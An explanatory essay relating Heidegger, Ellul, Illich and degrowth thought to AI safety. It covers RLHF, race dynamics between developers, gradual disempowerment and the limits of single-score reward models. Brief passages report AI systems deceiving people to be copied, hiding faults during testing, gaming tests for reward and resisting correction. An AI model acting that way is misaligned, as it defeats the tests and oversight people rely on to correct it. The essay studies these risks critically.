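# What degrowth and the philosophy of technology have to say to AI safety

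## What do these critics claim, and what are they criticising?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Computer scientists do much of it, and much of what they produce is technical, such as training methods, tests and tools for monitoring AI systems. Some philosophers, sociologists and ecological economists doubt that such work can achieve its aims, and hold that technical solutions to technological risk add to that risk (the compounding claim). The best known are the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and the ecological writers who reject economic growth as a goal.

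### AI safety, alignment and existential risk

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. The rest of AI safety includes keeping criminals from misusing a model, protecting it from theft, monitoring it in use and writing laws about it. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is still dangerous if the owner wants a bioweapon. An AI with badly wrong aims may be only a nuisance if its capabilities, meaning what it can do regardless of its aims, are weak.

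The difficulty comes from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line, so a system that scores well may not have the aims its developer intended. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) define the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems act in line with human intentions and values and cause no unintended harm, and they say that nobody has yet solved it. These economists are hostile to the growth economy in which AI companies operate, but most alignment researchers would agree with them on this point.

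The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that has learned only to continue text, and it usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any answer.
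3. The original model answers a great many new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm shifts the original model towards answers that score highly.

In the last step, developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model produced by the first step, because otherwise training tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates. RLHF's weakness is that it rewards answers people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or flattering. But it also makes a model much more pleasant to use, and OpenAI built ChatGPT with it in 2022.

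Existential risk is the possibility of an event that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, but a disaster that killed millions would not if the survivors could rebuild. Some researchers consider AI an existential risk because a system that outperformed people at nearly everything, and had aims its makers never intended, might resist correction, leaving no second attempt. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, while 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or more. These results are consistent, because many people expect things to go well and still see a risk that they would never accept from an aeroplane.

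### Three traditions of criticism

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), accepts the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends, but thinks it doesn't go deep enough. He argues that modern technology is first of all a way in which the world appears to us, as a stock of resources to be ordered and used. He calls this *Gestell*, usually translated "enframing". His example is a hydroelectric plant that turns the Rhine into a supplier of water pressure, whereas an old wooden bridge joined the banks without changing what the river was. He fears that people will lose the ability to see things in any other way. Sanderson (2025), in *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, finds no sign that nuclear annihilation or the loss of jobs to automation would have been his worry. Heidegger did not want to abolish technology. He hoped for what he called a free relationship to it,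 which Sanderson explains as being as free to put a device down as to use it. He was also a member of the Nazi party and, as Sanderson notes, never publicly renounced his membership or apologised for it.

Ellul (1912–1994) rejected Heidegger. According to Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, Ellul had concluded by 1934 that a man who misjudged politics so grossly could not help anyone understand the modern world. Ellul taught the history of institutions at Bordeaux, worked with the French Resistance and wrote theology as well as sociology. His main book, published in French in 1954 and in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964, is about technique, by which he means all methods chosen for their efficiency, in every field of life, with machines being only one kind. Matlack gives the example of standardised school tests, which lead teachers, officials and publishers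 to work on raising scores and lose sight of what education is for. Ellul argues that technique as a whole has outgrown human control, even where people govern single technologies well. Critics have complained since the 1960s that such a broad concept can explain any social change, and one sociologist objected that nobody could refute the thesis because it was largely true by definition. The closest Ellul came to a remedy was an "ethics of nonpower", under which people agree not to do everything they are able to do.

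The ecological tradition owes a great deal to the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated population, farming, industrial output, pollution and resource depletion together. They concluded that the earth probably could not support current rates of growth much beyond 2100, even with advanced technology. Part of the trouble is that growth by a constant percentage looks harmless until very late. The report illustrates this with a French riddle about a lily that doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. On day 29 it covers only half the pond, so an owner who waits until then to act has one day left. A year later, in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest who had withdrawn from Church service, extended the idea of limits from goods to services such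 as schooling and medicine. He wanted "convivial" tools, which widen what each person can do and control without a manager or a professional. The French word for degrowth, *décroissance*, dates from the same years, and a movement formed around it in the early 2000s. Degrowth means a planned, democratic reduction of energy and material use in rich countries, with wellbeing as the aim. It is one of several "post-growth" views, which reject the growth of gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal in rich countries.

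Most of these authors wrote before modern AI existed. Heidegger died in 1976, Ellul in 1994 and Illich in 2002, so anyone who applies their arguments to chatbots needs to justify doing so. O'Neill and colleagues found very little earlier work that connects post-growth thinking with AI; the main exception is a study by Pueyo that warned of superintelligent machines emerging under neoliberal capitalism. *Technique and Control*, an introduction to Ellul's sociology, applies him to AI in a single remark. It says that technicians keep claiming nobody can stop or even slow the development of general AI, despite its apparent dangers, and that this supports Ellul's view that human choice over technology has almost vanished. But developers' claims that their work is unstoppable mainly show what they believe or what suits them, and are poor evidence that they are right.

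### Four claims that people run together

Behind the compounding claim stand four separate claims. They call for different evidence, and several of the critics accept one while rejecting another.

One claim is that technology develops beyond human choice. Ellul's clearest example, in Matlack's account, is the adoption of automation by industry and the military, where technical possibility came first and the economic, political and moral reasons followed. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, also describes technology as autonomous, though he views this favourably. If the claim is true without qualification, laws, treaties and pauses cannot alter what gets built, and the only safety work worth doing is improving systems that are coming anyway. That would be an argument for technical alignment research, which is awkward for a critic of technical solutions. But Ellul offered his forecast on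 the condition that "man does not pull himself together and assert himself". Read like that, the claim describes a strong tendency, and it implies that refusing a technology is possible but takes deliberate, costly institutions. Heidegger rejects the unqualified version outright and says that enframing is never "a fate that compels".

Heidegger himself claims that the drive to control is a danger. He observes that people try to master technology as a tool, and that the wish to do so grows "all the more urgent the more technology threatens to slip from human control". This describes alignment research very well, since the field has grown along with the power of the models. Whether it is also a criticism depends on what the harm is supposed to be. Heidegger is concerned with harm to the people who do the controlling, who come to see everything, eventually including themselves, as material.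 If he is right, something could still go badly wrong even if alignment succeeded completely and nobody died. Later readers sometimes take him to mean that attempts at control make catastrophe more likely, for instance by giving a small group a tool too powerful for anyone to hold. That would be a reason to stop certain lines of research, but Heidegger's essay contains no evidence for this causal claim.

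Evidence is easier to find for the claim that fixes create new and larger problems. Illich describes two turning points in the history of medicine. Around 1913, a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a trained doctor. By the mid-1950s, medicine was itself causing sickness, for example through drug-resistant microbes and genetic damage from prenatal X-rays, and huge sums went on containing the damage. Illich concludes from cases like this that an enterprise that grows beyond a certain scale first defeats its own purpose and then threatens society. *Technique and Control* gives the example of car congestion, which leads to new motorways that often create more congestion.

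Medicine supports half of the claim. The new problems were real, and resistant microbes are a serious danger today. It is much harder to believe that the new problems were larger than the old ones, because life expectancy in rich countries kept rising for decades after Illich's second turning point. He would probably have credited sanitation and food, as he did for earlier gains, but even then doctors did too little harm to cancel the rise. His scheme also has a first turning point, at which the fix works, so the claim does not condemn AI safety methods in general. It implies that anyone who proposes one should estimate its total effect. For RLHF, that estimate would include making a model less likely to insult its users or help them poison someone, and also making the model easier to sell.

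The newest claim is that economic growth drives the risk. O'Neill and colleagues argue that competition, profit and speed push AI developers away from safety, and that advanced AI would be far more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth than in one that aims at enough for everyone. If so, some of the money and effort now spent on alignment should go into changing who owns AI companies and what those companies have to maximise, because an AI that faithfully served a reckless firm would be aligned with the wrong thing. Their claim that developers in a growth-based economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal is less convincing, since nothing in the three steps of RLHF refers to growth. Growth is more likely to affect safety through what companies choose to build and how much testing they skip.

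Ellul would have objected to this claim on other grounds. The biographical chapter of *Technique and Control* recounts that he noticed Soviet and capitalist economies had much the same aim, industrialisation at any cost, and decided that technique had replaced capital as the force that shapes society. In his view, a country could give up growth, remain devoted to efficiency and go on building the same machines. Illich thought that once an enterprise had grown destructive, it no longer mattered whether individuals, corporations or the state owned it. Post-growth writers want voters to direct technological change, so they have to deny that it is inevitable. Anyone who cites Ellul and the degrowth movement together in a single case against AI therefore needs to resolve this disagreement first.

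### When a claim matters for alignment

A claim bears on alignment strategy if accepting it changes what people should research, build, fund or refuse. If engineers have come to see rivers and forests as stock, that may be a real loss, but a laboratory could accept the claim and keep the same plans for next year. If a particular safety method adds more danger than it removes, because it attracts investment into dangerous capabilities, funders have a reason to move their money and researchers have a reason to keep the method to themselves or drop it. This test measures relevance, not truth, so each of the four claims still needs evidence.

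A follower of Heidegger will dislike the test, with some reason, because it requires philosophy to produce something usable, which is exactly the habit of mind Heidegger describes. The word "refuse" partly answers this objection, since someone who concludes that a certain system should not exist has changed the strategy, even if they propose nothing in its place.

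## Has technology escaped human choice?

Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964) contains both a strong and a mild version of the claim that technology develops beyond human choice. The last chapter opens with the strong version, calling it "vanity to pretend" that anyone can check or guide the technical world. The foreword gives the mild version, a forecast that three things could prove wrong: a general war that destroyed technological society, an act of God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat and set out to change the course of events. Matlack attributes some of Ellul's pessimism to the early 1950s, when the world war was a recent memory and the nuclear arms race had begun, but Ellul also gave an argument for his view.

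### Technique and its six characteristics

Ellul uses "technique" to mean any method chosen for its efficiency, which includes filing systems as well as lathes. All societies have had techniques, but he thinks they had a limited role before the eighteenth century. People had few tools and made up for poor ones with skill, methods spread slowly, and other motives often mattered more than output. When a New England family invited its neighbours to a "bee", a day of shared work, they gathered mostly for the company. Then five things coincided: a long build-up of technical experience, a growing population, an economy that could absorb change, the weakening of old institutions such as guilds, and a general intention to improve methods. Heystee (2023) points out in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* that this makes modern technique an accident of history, whereas Heidegger saw it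 as the outcome of a destiny thousands of years long.

One of the six characteristics Ellul attributes to modern technique is automatism, in which measurement replaces choice. He says that once someone has calculated that one method yields more than another, choosing between them is no more a decision than judging that 4 is greater than 3. If a bank compares its loan officers with an AI model and finds that the model costs less and has a lower default rate, the manager who approves the switch will hardly feel that she has decided anything.

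Self-augmentation means that techniques lead to more techniques without anyone planning the growth. Ellul's example is the kitchen waste-disposal unit, which polluted rivers, so engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into them. In AI, language models made it easy to produce fake reviews and student essays, so companies built detectors, and other companies built tools to evade the detectors. Ellul adds two laws: technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible, and it grows geometrically because each new technique can combine with all the others.

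Monism is the claim that techniques form a single whole, so nobody can keep the good parts and throw away the bad. An AI model that finds security holes in software is an example, since the same skill helps engineers close the holes and thieves exploit them.

That whole came about through the linking of techniques. The flying shuttle of 1733 created a shortage of yarn, the spinning jenny turned the shortage into a glut, and the power loom used up the glut. Factories then needed banks, railways and large cities, and the cities needed mass entertainment to make them bearable. AI has similar links. Data centres depend on chip factories and power stations, whose operators increasingly use AI to run them. An essay on Ellul in The New Atlantis gives an example of the harm tight links can do under strain. During the lockdowns of 2020, an American farmer whose eggs normally went to school cafeterias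 in liquid form had no equipment for grading and boxing them, and killed thousands of hens while supermarkets were short of eggs.

Universalism means that technique spreads to every country and every part of life. People all over the world now use the same few chatbots to write condolence letters as well as computer code.

The other characteristics lead to autonomy. Ellul holds that neither politics nor the economy sets the course of technique, and that moral judgement does not constrain it. *The Technological System*, the final chapter of *Technique and Control*, an introduction to Ellul, illustrates this with social media algorithms, which adjust themselves to users' behaviour and often end up promoting extreme content. But the chapter also mentions that these algorithms are programmed with the goal of maximising clicks or time on the site. Somebody at the company chose that goal, presumably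 for the advertising money, and could have chosen another.

### Has the loss of control already happened?

Heystee uses this account to criticize people who worry about AI, mainly the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of machines far more capable than people, and the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. He thinks the loss of control they fear has already happened. In his view, they look for a single machine that someone could confine or switch off, when the problem is a drive for efficiency throughout society. He also thinks they assume that people can still steer the development of AI, and that by placing the danger in the future, they lead readers to believe everything is under control today.

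This argument depends on "out of control" keeping one meaning, but the meaning changes. Heystee first defines the phrase as acting "in a way that is counter to human interests and/or purposes", with no obvious prospect of bringing the thing back in line with them. Bostrom's machine would fit this definition. Heystee argues that society fits too, because it pursues efficiency rather than human ends. But something can serve people's interests without aiming to, as Adam Smith's baker does when he works for money and his customers get their bread. Later Heystee declines to call technique "rogue" because schools and workplaces train people to want what an efficient society provides, so they feel no conflict with it. By this point "out of control" means that people's purposes aren't really their own. That is a serious criticism of a society, but it is different from saying that nobody can switch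 a machine off.

The difference matters because one of these conditions is much easier to reverse. A town can still close a street to cars even if nobody designed its traffic. Heystee says in a footnote that if enough individuals took a stand, they could change the direction of society, in which case society hardly meets his definition. He also defers to Bostrom and the Center on how likely a rogue AI is, so his paper gives no reason to worry less about one.

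His charge about steering is the one that should trouble alignment researchers. Bostrom advises programming advanced AI very carefully, with human values. If competition determines what companies build and how fast, there may be nobody able to follow that advice. The Center for AI Safety has noticed the problem, and Heystee cites its 2023 overview of catastrophic risks for the claim that the pursuit of efficiency is likely to guide AI development even at the expense of safety.

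### A race between two developers

Ellul often writes as if technique were a creature with a will. Heystee doesn't think he means this literally and tries to restate his theory in terms of what people do. The core of the theory survives. Ellul says that someone who sticks to traditional or moral methods enters a competition in which he "must suffer defeat", because whoever declines the more efficient method loses to whoever adopts it. This can happen even if nobody worships efficiency. But the more efficient method doesn't always win. Ellul credits German military technique with holding off an enemy about five times as strong for three years, yet the Germans lost. The rule also applies only to people who are competing, so a potter who sells a few bowls a year can ignore the factories.

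Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing the same kind of AI model. Each can hold back, spending another year on safety tests, or rush. The table shows how much each would gain, in billions of dollars, with A's gain first. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 3 each, though they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table contains only two sets of managers and their expected profits, though an observer might well say that the technology was driving the companies.

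Different profits would lead to a different result. If a government fines any company that rushes, a fine above 2 makes it worth holding back as long as the other company does, and a fine above 3 makes it worth holding back in any case. Between 2 and 3, each company will do what it expects the other to do, so both holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes. Inspections that show each company what the other is doing could settle which one occurs. If inspectors catch only half of those who rush, the fines have to be twice as large. The thresholds are also 2 and 3 under a binding contract that makes a company that rushes alone pay part of its winnings to the other.

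Danger can also lead the companies to hold back, but only if it threatens the companies themselves. If each rushed model carries a risk of disaster with an expected cost of *d* to each company, a company that rushes alone gets 8 − *d*, so it prefers to hold back when *d* is above 2. If the other company is rushing, a company gets 3 − 2*d* by rushing too and −*d* by holding back, so it prefers to hold back only when *d* is above 3. The table doesn't include harm to the public, so a rushed model that cost everyone else 100 billion wouldn't change either company's choice unless the victims could sue.

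The two also have more reason to hold back if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose this happens with probability *p* after each round, and that if either rushes, the other will rush in every later round. Always holding back is worth 6/(1 − *p*), and rushing now is worth 8 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*), so holding back is at least as good once *p* reaches 0.4. But a company that expects the first very advanced AI to decide the contest permanently will put *p* close to zero. Its managers then have a reason to race that comes entirely from their own forecast, which may be wrong.

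### Moloch, natural selection and gradual disempowerment

AI safety writers have arrived at much the same idea from game theory, biology and economics. The best-known version is Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after the child-devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others drop to $699, and before long the others start switching theirs off too. Alexander thinks spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have so far kept such contests from destroying everything people value, but that new technology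 will weaken most of these restraints. He hopes for a superintelligent AI with human values, powerful enough to end the contests for good. Ellul is sour about this kind of hope in his last chapter, where he says technicians who want to control technique always fall back on the principle that "a technical problem demands a technical solution."

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the case from evolution in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success at being copied, and AI models have all three, because developers make many variants and build on the ones that do well. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that are good at getting themselves copied, if necessary by deceiving people or gaining power over them. The comparison is weakened by the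 fact that developers choose what to copy, as dog breeders do, and breeders have produced some very docile animals. It works better where a model can hide a fault during testing, because developers can't select against a fault they don't see.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, but more because these institutions can't run without people. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Because companies need workers, workers have money, so companies make things workers want to buy.

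Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't. Investors prefer a workforce they can copy. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, and the shortage of skilled workers makes the machines more necessary. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people's influence over what it produces shrinks with them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence that government. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their say, or they might end up unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

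This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough. They also state Ellul's rule almost in his own terms: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." But they disagree with him about the present. Ellul thinks people already matter to technical development about as much as a coin matters to a slot machine, which it starts and then has no part in. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions still depend on people, and that this has protected people so far. The history of the labour movement supports this view, since workers who could stop a factory won better pay and shorter hours. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, Heystee is wrong to say that people have already lost control, and they have more left to lose than he thinks.

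The weakest step in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the claim that people who lose their economic usefulness will also lose power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in most rich democracies treat them rather well because they vote. Oil offers a rough test, because a state that lives on oil needs less of its people's labour. The Gulf monarchies fit the theory, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, does not. So institutions that people build beforehand may survive. But Norwegians still staff their own army and civil service, which they wouldn't do under full automation.

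Other researchers have since built on the idea or disputed it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and no single decisive event. It concludes that much of the risk has to be managed downstream, in how society absorbs AI and how people get what they need to live. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in the scenario makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He also suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

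This is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that by then people may have lost the means to stop it, because a strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs. And Roland's door looks different to someone who sees a rival about to go through it. But Jedlička has a good point about timing, since people can organise while employers still need them, and fear of a loss can lead them to do so before it happens.

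### Bicycles and boilers

*Technique and Control* describes technological determinism as "a standard charge" against Ellul, and the best evidence against determinism comes from the histories of particular machines. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of the early bicycle. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled model because it was fast and took nerve to ride, but women and older men thought it was dangerous because it threw riders over the handlebars. There was no one best bicycle, because these groups wanted different things, and it took about twenty years of argument and experiment before manufacturers settled on the low "safety" design. If efficiency depends on what people want from a machine, calculation can't replace choice in the way Ellul describes.

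One detail in the same study supports Ellul, however. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it until riders using it started winning races. People had chosen to race and to judge races by speed, but once they had, a racer who refused the faster tyre lost.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that societies build their values into technical standards and then forget that they did so. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people in the United States in the 36 years between 1816, when someone first proposed regulation, and 1852, when Congress imposed effective rules. Safer boilers were possible long before 1852, but they cost more, and an owner who bought one when competitors didn't would have been at a disadvantage. After 1852, a cheap boiler that was likely to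 burst no longer counted as efficient. In the race between A and B, this is equivalent to changing the numbers in the table.

### Did the atomic bomb have to come first?

Ellul's main example of monism is the atomic bomb. He argues that scientists had to develop the bomb before nuclear power because the bomb is the simpler application, and building a power station requires engineers to solve all the bomb's problems and several more. Heystee applies the same claim to AI, arguing that developers won't be able to choose the good techniques and leave the bad, and that calls for a pause will be ignored.

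The history of reactors does not support Ellul's claim that the bomb had to come first. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test. For the plutonium bomb, the reactor had to come first, because engineers needed working reactors to make the plutonium. One of the hardest problems at Los Alamos was how to crush a ball of plutonium evenly within microseconds, and building a power station does not require solving it. Canada never built a bomb, but it did build power reactors that ran on natural uranium.

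The weapon came first because of the war. Ellul admits that the state was "certainly the deciding factor" and that it would not have spent so much on atomic research without military aims. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, a few pages earlier, that the existing state of technique alone determines what comes next. Computers have a similar history. *The Technological System* recounts that the American military wanted an early electronic computer for artillery calculations, and later paid for the network that became the internet.

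A weaker kind of monism does hold up, because a civil technology can make a weapon easier to build. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium produced in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The AI model that finds security holes is a similar case. But the dangerous use doesn't have to come first. Governments and companies can influence the order, for instance by giving such a model to the maintainers of important software some months before anyone else gets it.

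### What is left of the claim

No evidence could count against some of Ellul's arguments. If someone uses a machine badly, he says that this was not a technical use. If people abandon a harmful technique, he counts that as an improvement in technique. If the state intervenes on moral grounds, he expects the intervention to do harm or have no effect, and if it works, he calls it political technique. On these terms, the boiler law confirms his theory, and so would a worldwide ban on advanced AI. But people who want such a ban care whether anyone builds the AI, and his theory would count as correct either way.

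Ellul's forecasts have not held up well. He noted that capitalists sometimes bought the patents on new machines to keep them out of use, and predicted that the automatic progress of technique would crush capitalism for getting in its way. Sixty years later, capitalism has outlived the Soviet Union, and *The Sociology of Technique*, another chapter of the same introduction, says that corporations can still ignore or suppress inventions for profit. The essay in The New Atlantis points out that Ellul's claim that nothing escapes technique is false if taken literally, since some small farms did well outside the food system that failed in 2020. It suggests reading him as describing the rules of a game that most people happen to be playing.

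According to these rules, a new method will spread among rivals, even if all of them would rather it didn't, when three conditions hold. The rivals are competing for something none of them can do without, the method gives a large advantage to whoever uses it, and nobody can make all of them bear the harm it causes or check that they are all holding back. This claim could be refuted by evidence, unlike many of Ellul's, and the fish farms, racing cyclists and steamboat owners all fit it.

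Competition between AI companies fits the first two conditions fairly well. Whether it fits the third depends on laws, inspections and agreements between states, and governments have halted some other technologies. Acting quickly enough may be harder. Many of the Americans who wanted safer boilers were passengers and crew, whose fares and labour the owners needed, and they still waited thirty-six years. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that ordinary people have influence largely because institutions need them, a public that waits that long for rules on AI may have much less influence left.

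## Is the wish to control AI part of the danger?

People who want to control AI usually see it as a tool that might escape their control. Heidegger agreed that technology is a tool, but he thought this view left out the most important thing about it. His explanation begins with a silver chalice. He thought the silver, the shape a chalice needs and the religious rite it will serve all share responsibility for the chalice, and the silversmith considers them and brings them together. For Heidegger, making a thing therefore means helping it to appear as what it is, and every kind of making is a way of "revealing" the world.

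### How a river becomes a reserve

Modern technology also reveals the world, but in Heidegger's view it does so by making demands on it. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. A coal company treats a stretch of land as a coal deposit. It digs up the coal and stockpiles it so that its heat is available on demand to make steam, which runs a factory. Each step serves the next, and the aim throughout is "the maximum yield at the minimum expense".

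Heidegger calls things in this condition *Bestand*, or "standing reserve", which means whatever stands on call for further use. An airliner waiting on a runway is standing reserve because it is there to be ready for take-off. So is the Rhine once a power plant has dammed it. Even as a river in a landscape, Heidegger says, the Rhine is there for tour groups sent by the holiday industry. Enframing is his word for the way of revealing in which everything appears as standing reserve. Computing power that customers rent by the second from a data centre is a very clear example. Sanderson illustrates what people stand to lose with the example of a forest, which they might once have seen as sacred and now see as wood.

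People become part of the reserve too, and Heidegger mentions the phrase "human resources" and talk of a clinic's supply of patients. His best example is a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same paths as his grandfather. Whether he knows it or not, he works for the timber industry, which supplies cellulose for the paper used in newspapers and magazines, and the magazines supply the public with opinions. People who compare chatbot answers for a living are in a similar position. They read two pieces of advice and decide which is better, as their grandparents might have done, but their decision is recorded as a row in a dataset.

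This is why we should expect the will to master technology to grow as technology slips from control. Someone who sees the world as material to be ordered will see a dangerous machine as material that isn't in order yet. To them, the obvious response is a better method of control, and if that fails, the failure seems like a reason to find a better one still. It never seems sensible to ask whether the wish for control is part of the trouble. According to Heidegger, nobody planned this, and there is no "demonry of technology" behind it.

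Some of Heidegger's history is shaky. Medieval millers used weirs and ponds to hold back water until they needed it, so people were storing rivers' energy long before power plants existed. A larger problem is his claim that enframing covers everything. According to Plunkett (2024), a key part of Heidegger's complaint is that the modern world prevents people from understanding nature as anything but a set of resources. Yet in 1975, the year before Heidegger died, farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, on the Rhine near his home in Freiburg, and the station was never built. Some of them were worried about their grapes, which are a resource, but many also wanted to protect a place they loved. Enframing looks more like a strong habit, especially among people who manage things, than the only way people can now see the world.

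### The drive to optimise, and letting go

Thomson (2025) argues in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* that enframing developed in two stages. From Descartes onwards, Europeans thought of themselves as minds facing a world of objects, which they set out to know and master. Later they applied the same methods to themselves and became one more thing to manage. Heidegger first recognised this in Nazi eugenics, which treated human beings as breeding stock. Thomson calls the result the "optimization imperative", a drive to get the most for the least out of everything, including oneself. A mild example is a woman who tracks her step count and sleep score and tries to improve both.

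Thomson regards the rush to control technology as a symptom of this drive. One of his examples is students who cheat with AI. If schools let students think of education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, cheating is rational, and better detection software won't change their motive. Thomson would rather teach students that education is for developing their own abilities and using them on the problems of their time. He thinks this would prevent the problem from developing, which is optimistic, because a student who loves philosophy may still need to pass a chemistry exam and pay rent. But he is right about detection, and alignment has a close parallel. If a model games its tests because training rewards high scores, its developer can add a test for gaming, but training may then reward the model for beating that test too.

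Heidegger recommended *Gelassenheit*, a word from the German mystics that translators render as "releasement". In a 1955 speech in his home town, Messkirch, he said people should say yes and no to technical devices at the same time, letting them into daily life while remaining able to let them go. A driver does this if she uses satellite navigation in a strange city but can still find her way around her own without it. Heidegger also asked his listeners to keep up a slower kind of thinking, which considers what things mean, alongside the calculating kind that plans and computes, and he granted that both are necessary. He also wanted them to stay open to the possibility that technology has a meaning nobody has yet understood.

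Thomson adds that devices themselves can help people resist the drive to optimise. Someone who looks through a telescope or composes on a synthesizer may discover something they weren't looking for and had no plan to use.

### What a single score leaves out

Preference learning is a good place to find out whether any of this bears on AI, because it turns what people value into a number. The reward model in RLHF usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a score, *r*, and uses the scores to predict which answer a rater will prefer:

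P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B))

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a more general rule, in which people choose an option with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × its expected utility). *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. With two options and *β* set to 1, this rule is the Bradley-Terry formula.

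Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her father, who is 84, has fallen twice and wants to keep living alone. Answer A recommends persuading him to move into a care home. Answer B explains how to make his house safer. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A because they put safety first, and 40 prefer B because they think the decision is his. The reward model fits these ratings when its scores give A a 60% chance of being preferred, which means exp(*r*A − *r*B) = 60/40 = 1.5. A's score is then about 0.41 higher than B's.

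Very different groups of raters could produce the same 0.41. They might all find the answers nearly equal, and each pick A six times out of ten. Or 60 out of 100 might slightly prefer A while the other 40 find it outrageous. Nobody can tell from the number whether the raters disagreed about something important or barely cared. The number also leaves out their reasons, which the woman would probably have found more useful than the verdict.

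The last step of training can make this worse, to a degree that depends on *k*, the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. In theory, training multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp(0.41/*k*). If the original model gave both answers equally often and *k* is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. If *k* is 0.1, which is within the range developers use, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives A about 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters thought the father should decide.

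With three answers, the formula's scores can completely fail to show what most raters prefer. If a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters had no preferences.

Developers know about some of these problems. They give raters written guidelines, and in 2023 Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2. But the training algorithm still needed a single score, so Meta used the safety score when it was low or the request was risky, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A single score can also be adequate when raters care about much the same things, as most do when judging whether a translation reads well.

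Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call preference a "thin" concept, because knowing that someone ranks A above B doesn't reveal why. Concepts such as honesty, health and beauty are "thick" because they both describe and judge a thing. People construct their preferences from values like these, often on the spot, so a system that has learned only the preferences may go wrong in a new situation. Some values can't be compared on a single scale. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without thinking them equal, since an extra hundred dollars on one side wouldn't settle the choice. If a form required her to pick one, it would record a preference she doesn't have.

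Their alternative models a decision in three stages: people judge the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another as far as they can, and then decide. They would restrict reward learning to narrow tasks and to situations where people are willing to make such trade-offs. A general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, much as a doctor follows the standards of medicine rather than granting every wish. The people affected should negotiate those standards.

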